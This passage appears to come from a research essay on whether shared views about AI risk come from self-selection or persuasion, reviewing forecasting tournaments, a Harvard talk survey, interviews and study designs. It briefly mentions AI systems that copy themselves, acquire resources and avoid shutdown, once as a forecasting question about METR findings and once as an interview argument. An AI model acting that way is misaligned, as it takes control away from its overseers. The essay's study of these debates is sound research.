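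Better judgement is a weaker explanation. If people held one package because they were better at predicting the future, their short-term forecasts should also be more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. However, only 38 of the 172 questions in its forecasting tournament had known answers at the time of the analysis, and these covered subjects such as renewable energy as well as AI.

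Nobody has yet shown that beliefs about AI risk are more tightly correlated than individual reasoning would produce, whether among the worried, the sceptical or accelerationists. Shared premises can explain the links Field found between beliefs, and the forecasting studies mostly compared groups rather than measuring how individuals' beliefs correlate. But a sample of 111 could easily miss the small rise in correlation that social influence produced in the 1,000-person example. A better test would ask a broad sample two logically independent questions, such as when AGI will arrive and whether open release is harmful, and compare people who agree about what kind of thing AI will be.

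## Whether people change their minds after debate, persuasion or joining a community

If communities influence what people believe about AI risk, some people should change their minds when they hear new arguments or work with new colleagues. Researchers have looked for such changes in long debates between people who disagree, and in single talks or interviews that present the case for worry. Both are much easier to study than the effect of spending years in a safety organisation, an AI company or a university department.

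### Two long debates

The larger debate, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters to estimate the risks from AI, engineered diseases, nuclear war and climate change. They made their first forecasts in private, then discussed them in teams online. The organisers paid cash prizes to the people whose contributions their teammates found most useful, which gave everyone a reason to argue well. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that after four months neither side had materially moved the other.

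In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with fewer people and a single topic. Their 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed. They read background material, made forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

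Ezra Karger, who worked on both projects, gave the tournament's figures for AI in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The table lists the medians from both projects.

| Group | Event by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 0.5% | 0.38% |
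| Concerned participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Both groups' estimates fell in 2022. The experts' estimate halved, which looks like persuasion, but the superforecasters' estimate moved slightly further from the experts' higher figure. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' estimate went from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times. Karger said that this change was statistically significant if the forecasts were independent, which is doubtful when people have spent months talking to each other. He also thought that news of growing attention to AI safety during the tournament might have reassured the experts.

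Dropouts could also explain part of the fall. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Suppose five experts start at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, with a median of 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 3%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Karger thought that the people who left would probably not have changed their forecasts much, and that the final figures were still representative. But he agreed that the dropouts were a big problem for measuring change.

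In 2023 the concerned group's median fell by five points. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed the change to something outside the study, the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The debate might have had more influence on the other three.

### How recruitment shaped the groups

The participants in both projects had already sorted themselves. The organisers advertised the tournament on the effective altruism forum, and *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* asked anyone interested to answer some questions about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts who took part had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the tournament report that a commenter quoted. Three superforecasters told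 Karger they refused to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong, and he suspected that some very worried experts stayed away because they would rather spend the time reducing the risks.

The 2023 study sorted participants by design. Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had given very low forecasts in the tournament for one group, and people recommended for their ability to argue the worried side well for the other. The 250-fold gap at the start therefore resulted from recruitment, and neither group included undecided people.

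This makes the study a good test of whether committed opponents can convert each other, but not of how easily people in general change their minds. The selection also makes small changes hard to interpret. If researchers choose people because their forecasts were extremely low and ask them again later, the new forecasts will usually be a little less extreme by chance alone. This effect is enough to explain a rise from 0.10% to 0.12%.

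The sceptics also don't represent accelerationists. Many of them thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who thinks the danger is negligible and wants AI developed as fast as possible might have reacted quite differently to the same eight weeks.

### Why argument moved so few people

In the 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other's arguments, because each group could summarise the other's well. Karger also saw no evidence that participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours instead of 50 or 100.

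The tournament's discussions are easier to criticise. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten most of the details. Their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, described some as excellent and others as like two ten-year-olds arguing. In one type of exchange, an expert would defer to a book by the philosopher Toby Ord when making a forecast. A superforecaster who did not trust Ord would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion would go no further.

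Karger and colleagues argue that four months of discussion should have brought participants closer together if they had weighed the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

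That last finding could arise without any bias in how people weigh evidence. Someone whose friends and colleagues nearly all worry about AI will tend to overestimate how common the worry is, because their sample is unusual. A superforecaster who mostly talks to other superforecasters could underestimate it for the same reason. Extreme long-run forecasts could also follow from a sincere belief that little will happen until AI becomes very capable, and that a great deal will then happen at once.

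The participants also lacked evidence that both sides would accept. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. The best one asked whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. On average, the answer would close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, partly because the sceptics, in 2023, gave the finding a probability of about 1%. They were open to this kind of evidence, and the finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%.

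In other fields, opponents can run experiments together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asks scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent whether either of them had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Some of the last group said that new studies had shown when each side's theory held. No experiment could test predictions about human extinction by 2100 in this way, so it is less surprising that beliefs moved little in the AI debates.

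People can eventually check short-term forecasts against what happened. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's first 38 answers. It found that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Experts had given it 8.6%. The result gave superforecasters more reason than experts to revise their views, and they may have done so. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, compared with 2046 for experts. By the Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did.

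The two projects used different panels and definitions, so this reversal doesn't show that any individual changed their mind. But it is consistent with progress in AI having changed superforecasters' views more than four months of argument had. In the 2025 results, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, so neither group had much reason to defer to the other in general.

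### Whose change of mind would count

Rosenberg and colleagues also wrote roughly 40 questions about the coming years and asked participants to predict how each answer would change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. She expects to lower her estimate to 6.2% if the event happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. Finding out would move her estimate by about 7.5 points on average, so the event matters a lot to her view.

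Each group expected to learn most from whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. For the concerned participants, those people were alignment researchers. For the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, the question was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 to 5% or more. Neither group's top questions included a change of mind on the other side. Karger thought this showed "who people are deferring to, or whose beliefs people respect".

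The Institute gives two possible interpretations. Participants may defer to their social or intellectual peers, which it calls normative influence. Or, when people whose reasoning they trust, such as other superforecasters, change their minds, they may infer that surprising new information has come out. The Institute calls this informational influence and considers it more likely.

Participants would learn much less from a change of mind on the other side, which seems odd if information is what matters. Their starting estimates may be part of the reason. A sceptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% has almost no room to go lower if alignment researchers become less worried. A concerned participant at 20% has little reason to go higher on hearing that superforecasters have reached 5%. Participants could therefore have given these answers without ignoring the other camp, but Weatherall and O'Connor's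 model of mistrust would predict the same answers.

These were predictions about hypothetical events, and Karger said he had seen no good data on whether people can forecast their own changes of mind. If the predictions are right, they help explain why so few people changed their minds. A superforecaster who has private doubts but waits for other superforecasters to change their minds first gives them no reason to change theirs.

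### One evening at Harvard

People who have not yet taken a side may be easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered questions and objections for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took audience questions for another 13. Attendees could fill in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of the 89 people they could match, so Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk.

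For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints of these ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change theirs.

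The effect depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier exposure | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

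Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall in their average could easily be due to chance. The larger changes among people who knew less are more convincing, and they make sense because someone hearing the shutdown argument for the first time learns more from it than someone who has heard it many times.

However, Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might underestimate how much they had known before, and those who had learned nothing might overestimate it. Low reported exposure would then be linked to large changes even if the two groups had started out equally well informed.

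The study also had no control group. Some attendees might have given a different answer an hour later without hearing any talk, or felt they were expected to give a higher number. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 had no matching second one. If none of the 40 had changed their estimates, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Kestin and Soares measured the change within minutes of the event, so their results don't show how much of it lasted a week.

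The audience was already very worried before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave an average answer of 16.2% to a similar question. The Harvard attendees' average started 34 points higher, and the event raised it by about six points. If the whole 34-point gap was due to the kind of person who attends such a talk, sorting would have had more than five times as much effect as persuasion that evening.

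That comparison is very rough. The AI researchers were not told to assume that AI companies would face little interference, and they could write in any number. AI also improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, which could have raised everyone's estimates. Most attendees were not AI researchers, so the gap partly reflects a difference between professions. Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of attendees agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates asked about the same statement in 2024. Only four of the 89 attendees were undergraduates.

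Some of the 34 points may reflect earlier persuasion, since 73 of the 89 attendees had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments. For example, a woman who became alarmed after reading the book in January and went to hear its author in March would count as a worried person who sorted herself into the audience, because she changed her mind two months before the survey.

People can also change the number they give without learning anything about AI. As part of the tournament project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When the researchers showed the same people the probabilities of various rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people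 chose the lowest number available. Karger noted that these people might have meant only that the risk was very low. An hour of conversation about extinction could push people's numbers the other way, partly by changing what seems like a normal answer.

### Conversations with researchers

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had papers at large machine learning conferences. Gates asked when they expected very general AI and then presented two arguments. The first was that capable systems might not do exactly what their designers intend, and the second was that such systems would have reasons to avoid shutdown and acquire resources. The researchers split over whether each argument was sound.

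Five or six months later, Gates asked the interviewees whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. About half of the 82 who answered said it had, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so it could not have caused these changes.

This is better evidence of lasting influence than a survey taken as people leave a lecture. But the researchers were reporting on themselves to their interviewer, and some may have wanted to be polite. A "lasting effect" could also mean becoming more sceptical after finding the arguments weak. Gates did not compare these researchers with similar ones who had no interview, so it is hard to know how many would have changed their views anyway.

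Field's small reading experiment, by contrast, found no clear change. In a one-to-one conversation, a researcher can raise her own objection and hear a reply, whereas a written passage covers only the objections its author thought of.

### After people join

Members of a community hear its arguments for years, usually from people they like, and may depend on some of those people for work. A 2019 survey of effective altruists by the research organisation Rethink Priorities came closer to measuring how members' views change. About four in ten respondents said the cause they thought most important had changed since they joined. Of those who had switched, more than half moved towards reducing catastrophic risks and protecting the long-term future, and more than half moved away from global poverty.

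Many members therefore changed their minds after joining, which sorting on belief alone cannot explain. It is less clear from the survey why they did. Arguments, the approval of friends or progress in AI could have changed their minds, and they would have seen news of that progress even if they hadn't joined. Catastrophic risk also includes nuclear war and engineered diseases, so some of them may not have become more worried about AI. Respondents also had to remember their earlier beliefs, and people who disliked the movement's new direction may have left before the survey. Such departures would also affect any comparison between new and long-standing members.

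Safety courses and fellowships would be a good place to measure beliefs before and after, because they have fixed start and end dates and a steady supply of newcomers, but the figures MATS publishes are about careers.

The best-known accounts from AI companies come from people who left, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon. We can learn little from their cases about an engineer who arrives with no opinion about catastrophe, stays for ten years and sees her shares rise in value. She might adopt her employer's optimism about its own safety work, or become more worried because she sees unreleased models fail, and she would have little reason to announce either change.

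An experiment that lasts one evening, or even one month, cannot settle what joining a community does to someone's beliefs, because influence that accumulates and influence that wears off would give the same result over that period. Suppose a newcomer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and joins a community whose members average 50%, and conversations with them close 5% of the remaining gap each month. After one month she has moved only two points, a change that a study the size of the Harvard survey could easily miss. If the monthly changes accumulate, she will put the chance at about 48% after five years. If each month's effect wears off before the next month begins, she will never get much above 12%.

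The same calculation works for a worried engineer who joins a sceptical company, or an undecided investor who joins an accelerationist circle. It could also overstate the effect of the later years. The Harvard results suggest that people move most when the arguments are new to them, so a member's views might change mostly in the first few weeks. The 2022 and 2023 debates would have missed that change too, because nearly all the participants had settled on a view long before the organisers recruited them.

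## How to tell sorting from persuasion

A one-time survey of a safety organisation's worried employees can't show whether they arrived worried or became worried at work, however many people it includes. Studies of economics students have the same problem. Allgood, Bosshardt and colleagues found that graduates who had studied more economics usually held views on public policy closer to those of American economists. They may have learned those views in class, or people who already thought like economists may have chosen to take more economics classes.

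Comparing newcomers with long-standing members doesn't separate sorting from persuasion, because the long-standing members are the ones who stayed. Suppose that 60 of every 100 recruits to a safety organisation are convinced AI is dangerous and 40 have doubts. Each year, 10% of the convinced and 30% of the doubters leave. After three years, about 44 convinced members and 14 doubters remain, so 76% of the long-standing members are convinced, compared with 60% of the newcomers, even though nobody has changed their mind. For the same reason, if an AI company loses worried staff faster than unworried staff, its long-standing staff would be less worried than its newcomers.

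### Why records of friendships are not enough

A researcher could instead follow people and their friends for several years and check whose views changed first. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that this usually fails too. If people choose friends who share an unmeasured trait, and that trait also affects their later behaviour, the researcher can't tell from the records how much of the similarity between friends comes from influence.

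Shalizi and Thomas start with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A boy called Ian might say yes because Joey's example would inspire him, because both boys are thrill-seekers who became friends through a love of roller coasters, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is falling down. Stopping Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him.

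Suppose half of a group of researchers are theorists, who enjoy abstract theory, and half are builders, who prefer building things. Each has one close friend, and 80% of friendships join people of the same type. In 2022, 60% of the theorists and 20% of the builders are worried about AI. New models then appear, and by 2024 half of the unworried theorists and a tenth of the unworried builders have become worried, each without listening to anyone else.

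Someone who doesn't know about the two types now looks at everyone who was unworried in 2022. Of those whose friend was already worried, 29% have become worried, compared with 20% of those whose friend was not. Worried friends therefore seem to be persuasive. In fact, people with a worried friend are simply more likely to be theorists, and theorists were more likely to become worried anyway. The following chain connects the two friends' beliefs, with each arrow running from cause to effect:

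friend's worry in 2022 ← friend's temperament → friendship ← own temperament → own worry in 2024

Temperament affected who became friends, so a person's temperament predicts their friends' temperaments but not those of strangers. Among pairs of friends, one person's past belief therefore predicts the other's future belief, even without influence. Controlling for people's own earlier beliefs doesn't remove this correlation, since everyone in the comparison was unworried in 2022. Controlling for temperament does remove it, because half of the unworried theorists and a tenth of the unworried builders became worried, whichever kind of friend they had.

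Researchers can try to measure every relevant trait, but they can't know whether they have measured them all. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger. The study matched people on 46 characteristics, but some other characteristic could still have affected both who became friends and who took up the service. For AI risk, the unmeasured trait might be a tolerance for strange conclusions or a taste for science fiction.

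Another method uses friendships that only one person acknowledges. If a student names a professor as a friend but the professor doesn't name the student, influence should flow mainly from professor to student. Christakis and Fowler used this idea in 2007 to argue that obesity spreads between friends. Shalizi and Thomas tested it by running 5,000 simulations of 400 people who never influenced one another. The people tended to befriend others like themselves and to name friends who were close to average on a hidden trait. In about 77% of the runs, the estimated influence was still greater from the named friend to the person who named them than in the other direction. Because there was no real influence, a sound test would have given that result in only about half the runs.

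Even if researchers knew all of people's traits, they could still mistake the effects of shared surroundings for persuasion. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats this problem separately from homophily. For example, two friends at an AI company may both become worried in the same month because they both saw an unreleased model misbehave.

Influence can also make it look as if a trait causes a belief. In another of Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, people made an initial choice by tossing a coin and then repeatedly copied their friends, with rare exceptions. Their traits had no effect on what they chose, but friends usually shared a trait, so the trait came to predict the choice. In one run the correlation became statistically significant in one direction and later in the other. So even if theorists were found to oppose open release, that would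 not show that a taste for theory leads people to oppose it.

Shalizi and Thomas suggest one test for influence that doesn't use data on friendships. A researcher splits the group into random halves, checks whether the earlier beliefs of one half help predict the later beliefs of the other, and repeats this with many splits. Shalizi and Thomas warn that the test may often miss real influence.

### What each explanation predicts

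The explanations make different predictions about people whom a survey of current members leaves out, such as rejected applicants and former members.

| Evidence | If sorting explains the shared views | If influence explains them |
|---|---|---|
| Views before entry | Recruits already agree with members | Recruits think much like people who never apply |
| Change after entry | No more than among similar outsiders | Towards the community's view |
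| People who narrowly miss admission | Years later, they agree with those who narrowly got in | Years later, they are further from the community's view than those who narrowly got in |
| People who move between camps | They agree with the new camp before they move | They change their views after they move |
| People who leave | They disagreed more than others before leaving | They thought like those who stayed, and may drift back afterwards |

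Sorting and persuasion can both occur in the same community. A safety organisation could recruit people who are already fairly worried about AI and then make them more worried, and an accelerationist circle could recruit optimists and make them more optimistic. Researchers then need to estimate how much each process contributes.

### Random offers and random roommates

A lottery is the strongest design, because chance decides who joins. Winners and losers should start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. If their beliefs differ later, the offer of a place is the likely cause.

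Pakistan has used a lottery to allocate visas for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. In 2006 nearly 140,000 people applied for 80,000 visas, according to a press report republished by CAIR, an American Muslim civil rights group. A survey team interviewed 1,600 of the applicants, half of them winners, six months after the pilgrims came home. *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer, 2009) found that the pilgrimage strengthened belief in equality among ethnic groups and Islamic sects, and led to more favourable attitudes towards women. Everyone who applied presumably took Islam seriously already, much as applicants to a safety fellowship already take AI risk seriously, but a month together still changed what the pilgrims believed.

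A fellowship with too many applicants could admit its clear favourites, reject the weakest and draw lots among the rest. It could also use a waiting list, but only if the order is random. If mentors put the keenest applicants at the top, the people who get a place will already differ from those who don't.

This design assumes that the offer affects beliefs only by getting people into the programme, and that researchers can reach losers as easily as winners. Losers may join a similar fellowship elsewhere, which would hide part of the effect. If losers who have moved on to other work ignore the follow-up survey, those who reply may be unusually committed. Some winners will turn down their places, but researchers should still count them as winners, because dropping them would let people's own choices back into the comparison. Even a perfect lottery measures only the effect on applicants, who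 may be easier to persuade than the public.

Organisers who don't want to reject people at random could instead randomise whom members live with. *Testing Intergroup Contact Theory Through a Natural Experiment* (2024) reports that without random assignment, students at an American university tended to sort by race when choosing roommates.

Strother, Piston and colleagues (2020), in *College roommates have a modest but significant influence*, used roommate assignments to study political views, surveying students at two American universities before and at the end of their first year. According to TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each other's political ideology*, the data covered more than 1,600 students, and only 24% changed how they described their politics, mostly by a small amount. Students tended to shift slightly toward their roommate's politics.

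The student body's views hardly changed overall, and if anything became slightly more conservative. People can therefore influence one another without changing the average, and a study that compares only averages before and after would miss that influence. A programme that houses its fellows, as MATS does, could assign rooms at random and check whether roommates' estimates of p(doom) converge.

*An Assessment of Health Behavior Peer Effects in Peking University Dormitories* points out that even randomly assigned roommates may behave alike because of their building. One solution is to use each roommate's views from before they met, which the building can't have caused. Strother said in PsyPost's *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time* (2021) that his data came from 2009–2010 and covered only the first year of college. Roommates' influence on each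 other would probably be harder to detect in a safety fellowship, because two roommates worried about AI have less to disagree about than a liberal and a conservative.

### Admission cut-offs

Many programmes would refuse to hold a lottery, but some score their applicants and admit everyone above a cutoff. Researchers can then compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed, as suggested earlier for grants. A jump in later beliefs at the cutoff is evidence of influence.

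Teach For America, which places graduates in low-income schools for two years, scored applicants' interviews in this way. Mo and Conn (2018), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, surveyed more than 32,000 people who had applied between 2007 and 2015 and found that taking part moved advantaged graduates' beliefs closer to those of disadvantaged Americans. Mo said in Vanderbilt University's *Teach for America service leads to empathy* (2017) that this wasn't simply because the programme was good at choosing people who already held such beliefs. Conn, Lovison and Mo (2022), in *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education*, used the same design to study views on education policy.

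The comparison fails if interviewers help applicants they favour get above the cutoff, or if people on one side of it are more willing to answer the survey. The second problem is more likely when the response rate is low, and only about a quarter of the 120,417 finalists reported in the online appendix to *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* are in the survey.

Without stronger assumptions, the result also applies only to people near the line (Rokkanen 2018). A fellowship might strongly influence its borderline recruits but have no effect on its strongest ones, who may have settled their views years earlier.

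People who narrowly get into a selective group also tend to rank near the bottom of it. Dasgupta, Mani and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Peers and Rank on Cognition, Preferences, and Personality*, compared students on either side of the admission cut-offs for colleges at an Indian university. Women who got into a selective college became less overconfident and less risk-averse, while men became less extraverted and less conscientious. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute these changes to the quality of students' peers and to concerns about rank. A fellow who was barely admitted may likewise adopt her colleagues' AI timelines because she feels less able than them. That would still be social influence, but a more confident recruit might not respond the same way.

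At MATS, each mentor's ranking would have its own line, with only a few people close to it.

### Panels that begin before entry

When admission to a group is neither random nor based on a score, researchers can question people before they join and repeatedly afterwards, and compare them with people who never join. Two studies used this approach to test whether economics courses make students selfish or only attract selfish students.

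*Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) compared students in four microeconomics courses with students in a nutrition course. According to Girardi's (2024) summary of the work, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, 207 of the 295 students completed a survey, which included games played for real money, at both the start and the end of the semester. The economics students began with a much better opinion of markets, slightly more right-wing politics and slightly less generosity. Over the semester they changed about as much as the nutrition students did, so the original differences came from sorting. The one possible exception was that economics students became less opposed to a highly restrictive immigration policy.

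In *Selection or indoctrination*, Bauman and Rose (2011) found evidence of both sorting and persuasion. When students at the University of Washington registered for classes each quarter, they could donate $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, or to a group that campaigned for affordable tuition. The records covered 8,743 students between 1999 and 2002. Bauman (2011) reports in *The Dismal Education* that about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a given quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. The figures for the tuition group were 10% and almost 15%.

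Taking economics classes had no significant negative effect on later giving by students who became economics majors, so the classes don't explain why those students gave less. But students who majored in something else did give less after taking economics.

If AI safety worked the same way, a university reading group could persuade many students who later became lawyers or bankers, while its future safety researchers arrived already convinced. A study that followed only the future safety researchers would find only sorting. The finding is therefore a reason to follow everyone who attends, but it doesn't predict what would happen in AI safety, because the reverse is also possible.

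The meaning of the donations is less clear. Econlib (2011) recounts the economist Steven Landsburg's objection that researchers have to consider what the two groups stood for. Someone who refuses to fund a left-leaning group may be conservative rather than selfish. In Stand-Up Economist's *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here*, Bauman quotes the paper's concession that students might give less to WashPIRG because they have become "more educated". A survey on AI risk would have the same problem if it used career choices to measure belief, since someone can take a safety job for the salary.

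These comparisons assume that people who join would otherwise have changed as much as people who don't. This assumption is harder to defend for AI, because someone who has just begun to worry is more likely to apply for a safety job, and her worry might have kept growing wherever she worked. The same problem arises when an undecided engineer is already becoming more optimistic as he joins an AI company. Surveying people several times before they join would help to reveal such trends.

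Panels also have to follow people who leave. In the earlier example, a researcher who lost track of the leavers would see the share of convinced recruits rise from 60% to 76%. Following all 100 would give 60% at both dates.

### People who move between camps

Comparing people before and after they change employer is the easiest design to carry out and the weakest of the four. If a researcher becomes more worried after moving from an AI company to a safety non-profit, her new colleagues may have influenced her, or she may have moved because she was already changing her mind.

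The comparison is more convincing when something unrelated to people's beliefs forces the move. When OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in 2024, for example, it moved the members to other teams. If they hadn't chosen their new teams, and those who landed in product teams had later become less worried than those who landed in research teams, influence would be a plausible explanation. A bankruptcy or a partner's new job in another city could force similar moves. These moves are rare, so researchers would probably need to combine data from many years.

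### How many people a study would need

Suppose several safety fellowships agree to a lottery and ask every applicant in the draw about AI risk, then ask again two years later. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. To compare the average answers of winners and losers, the number of people needed in each group is

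n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The expected difference *d* is measured in standard deviations. For a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, *n* is about 175. If applicants' estimates of p(doom) had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, that would be a shift of 7.5 points.

Detecting a tighter belief package takes more people. Suppose the correlation between expecting AGI soon and opposing open release is 0.3 among the losers and 0.5 among the winners. Statisticians first transform each correlation *r* so that its random error depends almost entirely on the sample size:

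z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This turns 0.3 into 0.3095 and 0.5 into 0.5493, a difference of 0.2398. The number needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2398² + 3 ≈ 276

The two groups together would need 552 people, more than the 446 fellows MATS had trained by early 2026. Even a sample of that size would detect only a large change. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, social influence raised the correlation across the whole population by just 0.10.

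Dropout and imperfect attendance increase the number of people needed. If a fifth of the people stop answering, each group needs about 219 people instead of 175. Attendance matters more if, for example, 80% of winners attend a fellowship and 20% of losers find a similar one. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations among those who attend because of the draw then produces a difference of only 0.18 between the groups, and each group needs about 485 people. Asking for views before the draw reduces the number needed. If first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answer cuts the 175 to about 89.

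Conformity can hide a link between beliefs by making them vary less, so researchers should also report whether the average answer changed and whether the spread of answers shrank.

An AI company's internship scheme or an accelerationist investor's startup programme could run the same study. Research limited to safety fellowships would show how those fellowships affect people, but not how other programmes do.

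### Separating persuasion from social reinforcement

If the winners become more worried, the lottery shows that the fellowship influenced them, but not whether they heard good arguments or wanted to fit in. Asking survey respondents separately for their independent impression and their final estimate would help distinguish the two.

Suppose winners' and losers' independent impressions both average 15%, but their final estimates average 30% and 18% respectively. The winners would seem to be deferring to their new colleagues. If the winners' independent impressions had also risen to 30%, persuasion would be more plausible, though not certain, because people can mistake other people's estimates for their own conclusions.

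Researchers can also compare private answers with public ones. They could tell a random half of the fellows that only an outside team will see their answers, and the other half that colleagues will see their answers with names attached. If the private average is 15% and the public average is 25%, some people are reporting more worry than they feel. The same test in a sceptical university department might show the opposite. But in a programme with 30 members, few may believe a promise of anonymity. And someone who has come to believe a claim through repetition will give the same answer in private.

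A stronger test would separate the effect of the fellowship's arguments from the effect of being around other fellows. Researchers could randomly assign applicants to join the full programme, study its readings alone at home, or receive nothing. Any change in the home readers' beliefs would be due to persuasion, since they have no colleagues to please. A larger change among the fellows would show that attending matters, although they would also hear more arguments in discussion.

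The survey could include a subject the programme doesn't teach, such as whether AI systems deserve moral concern. If fellows moved towards the community's position on that too, the readings alone would be a poor explanation. Researchers could then ask the fellows for their reasons, and ask again a few years after they leave. A fellow who found an argument convincing should still find it convincing in a new job, but a view that depended on her colleagues' approval should weaken once she no longer sees them.
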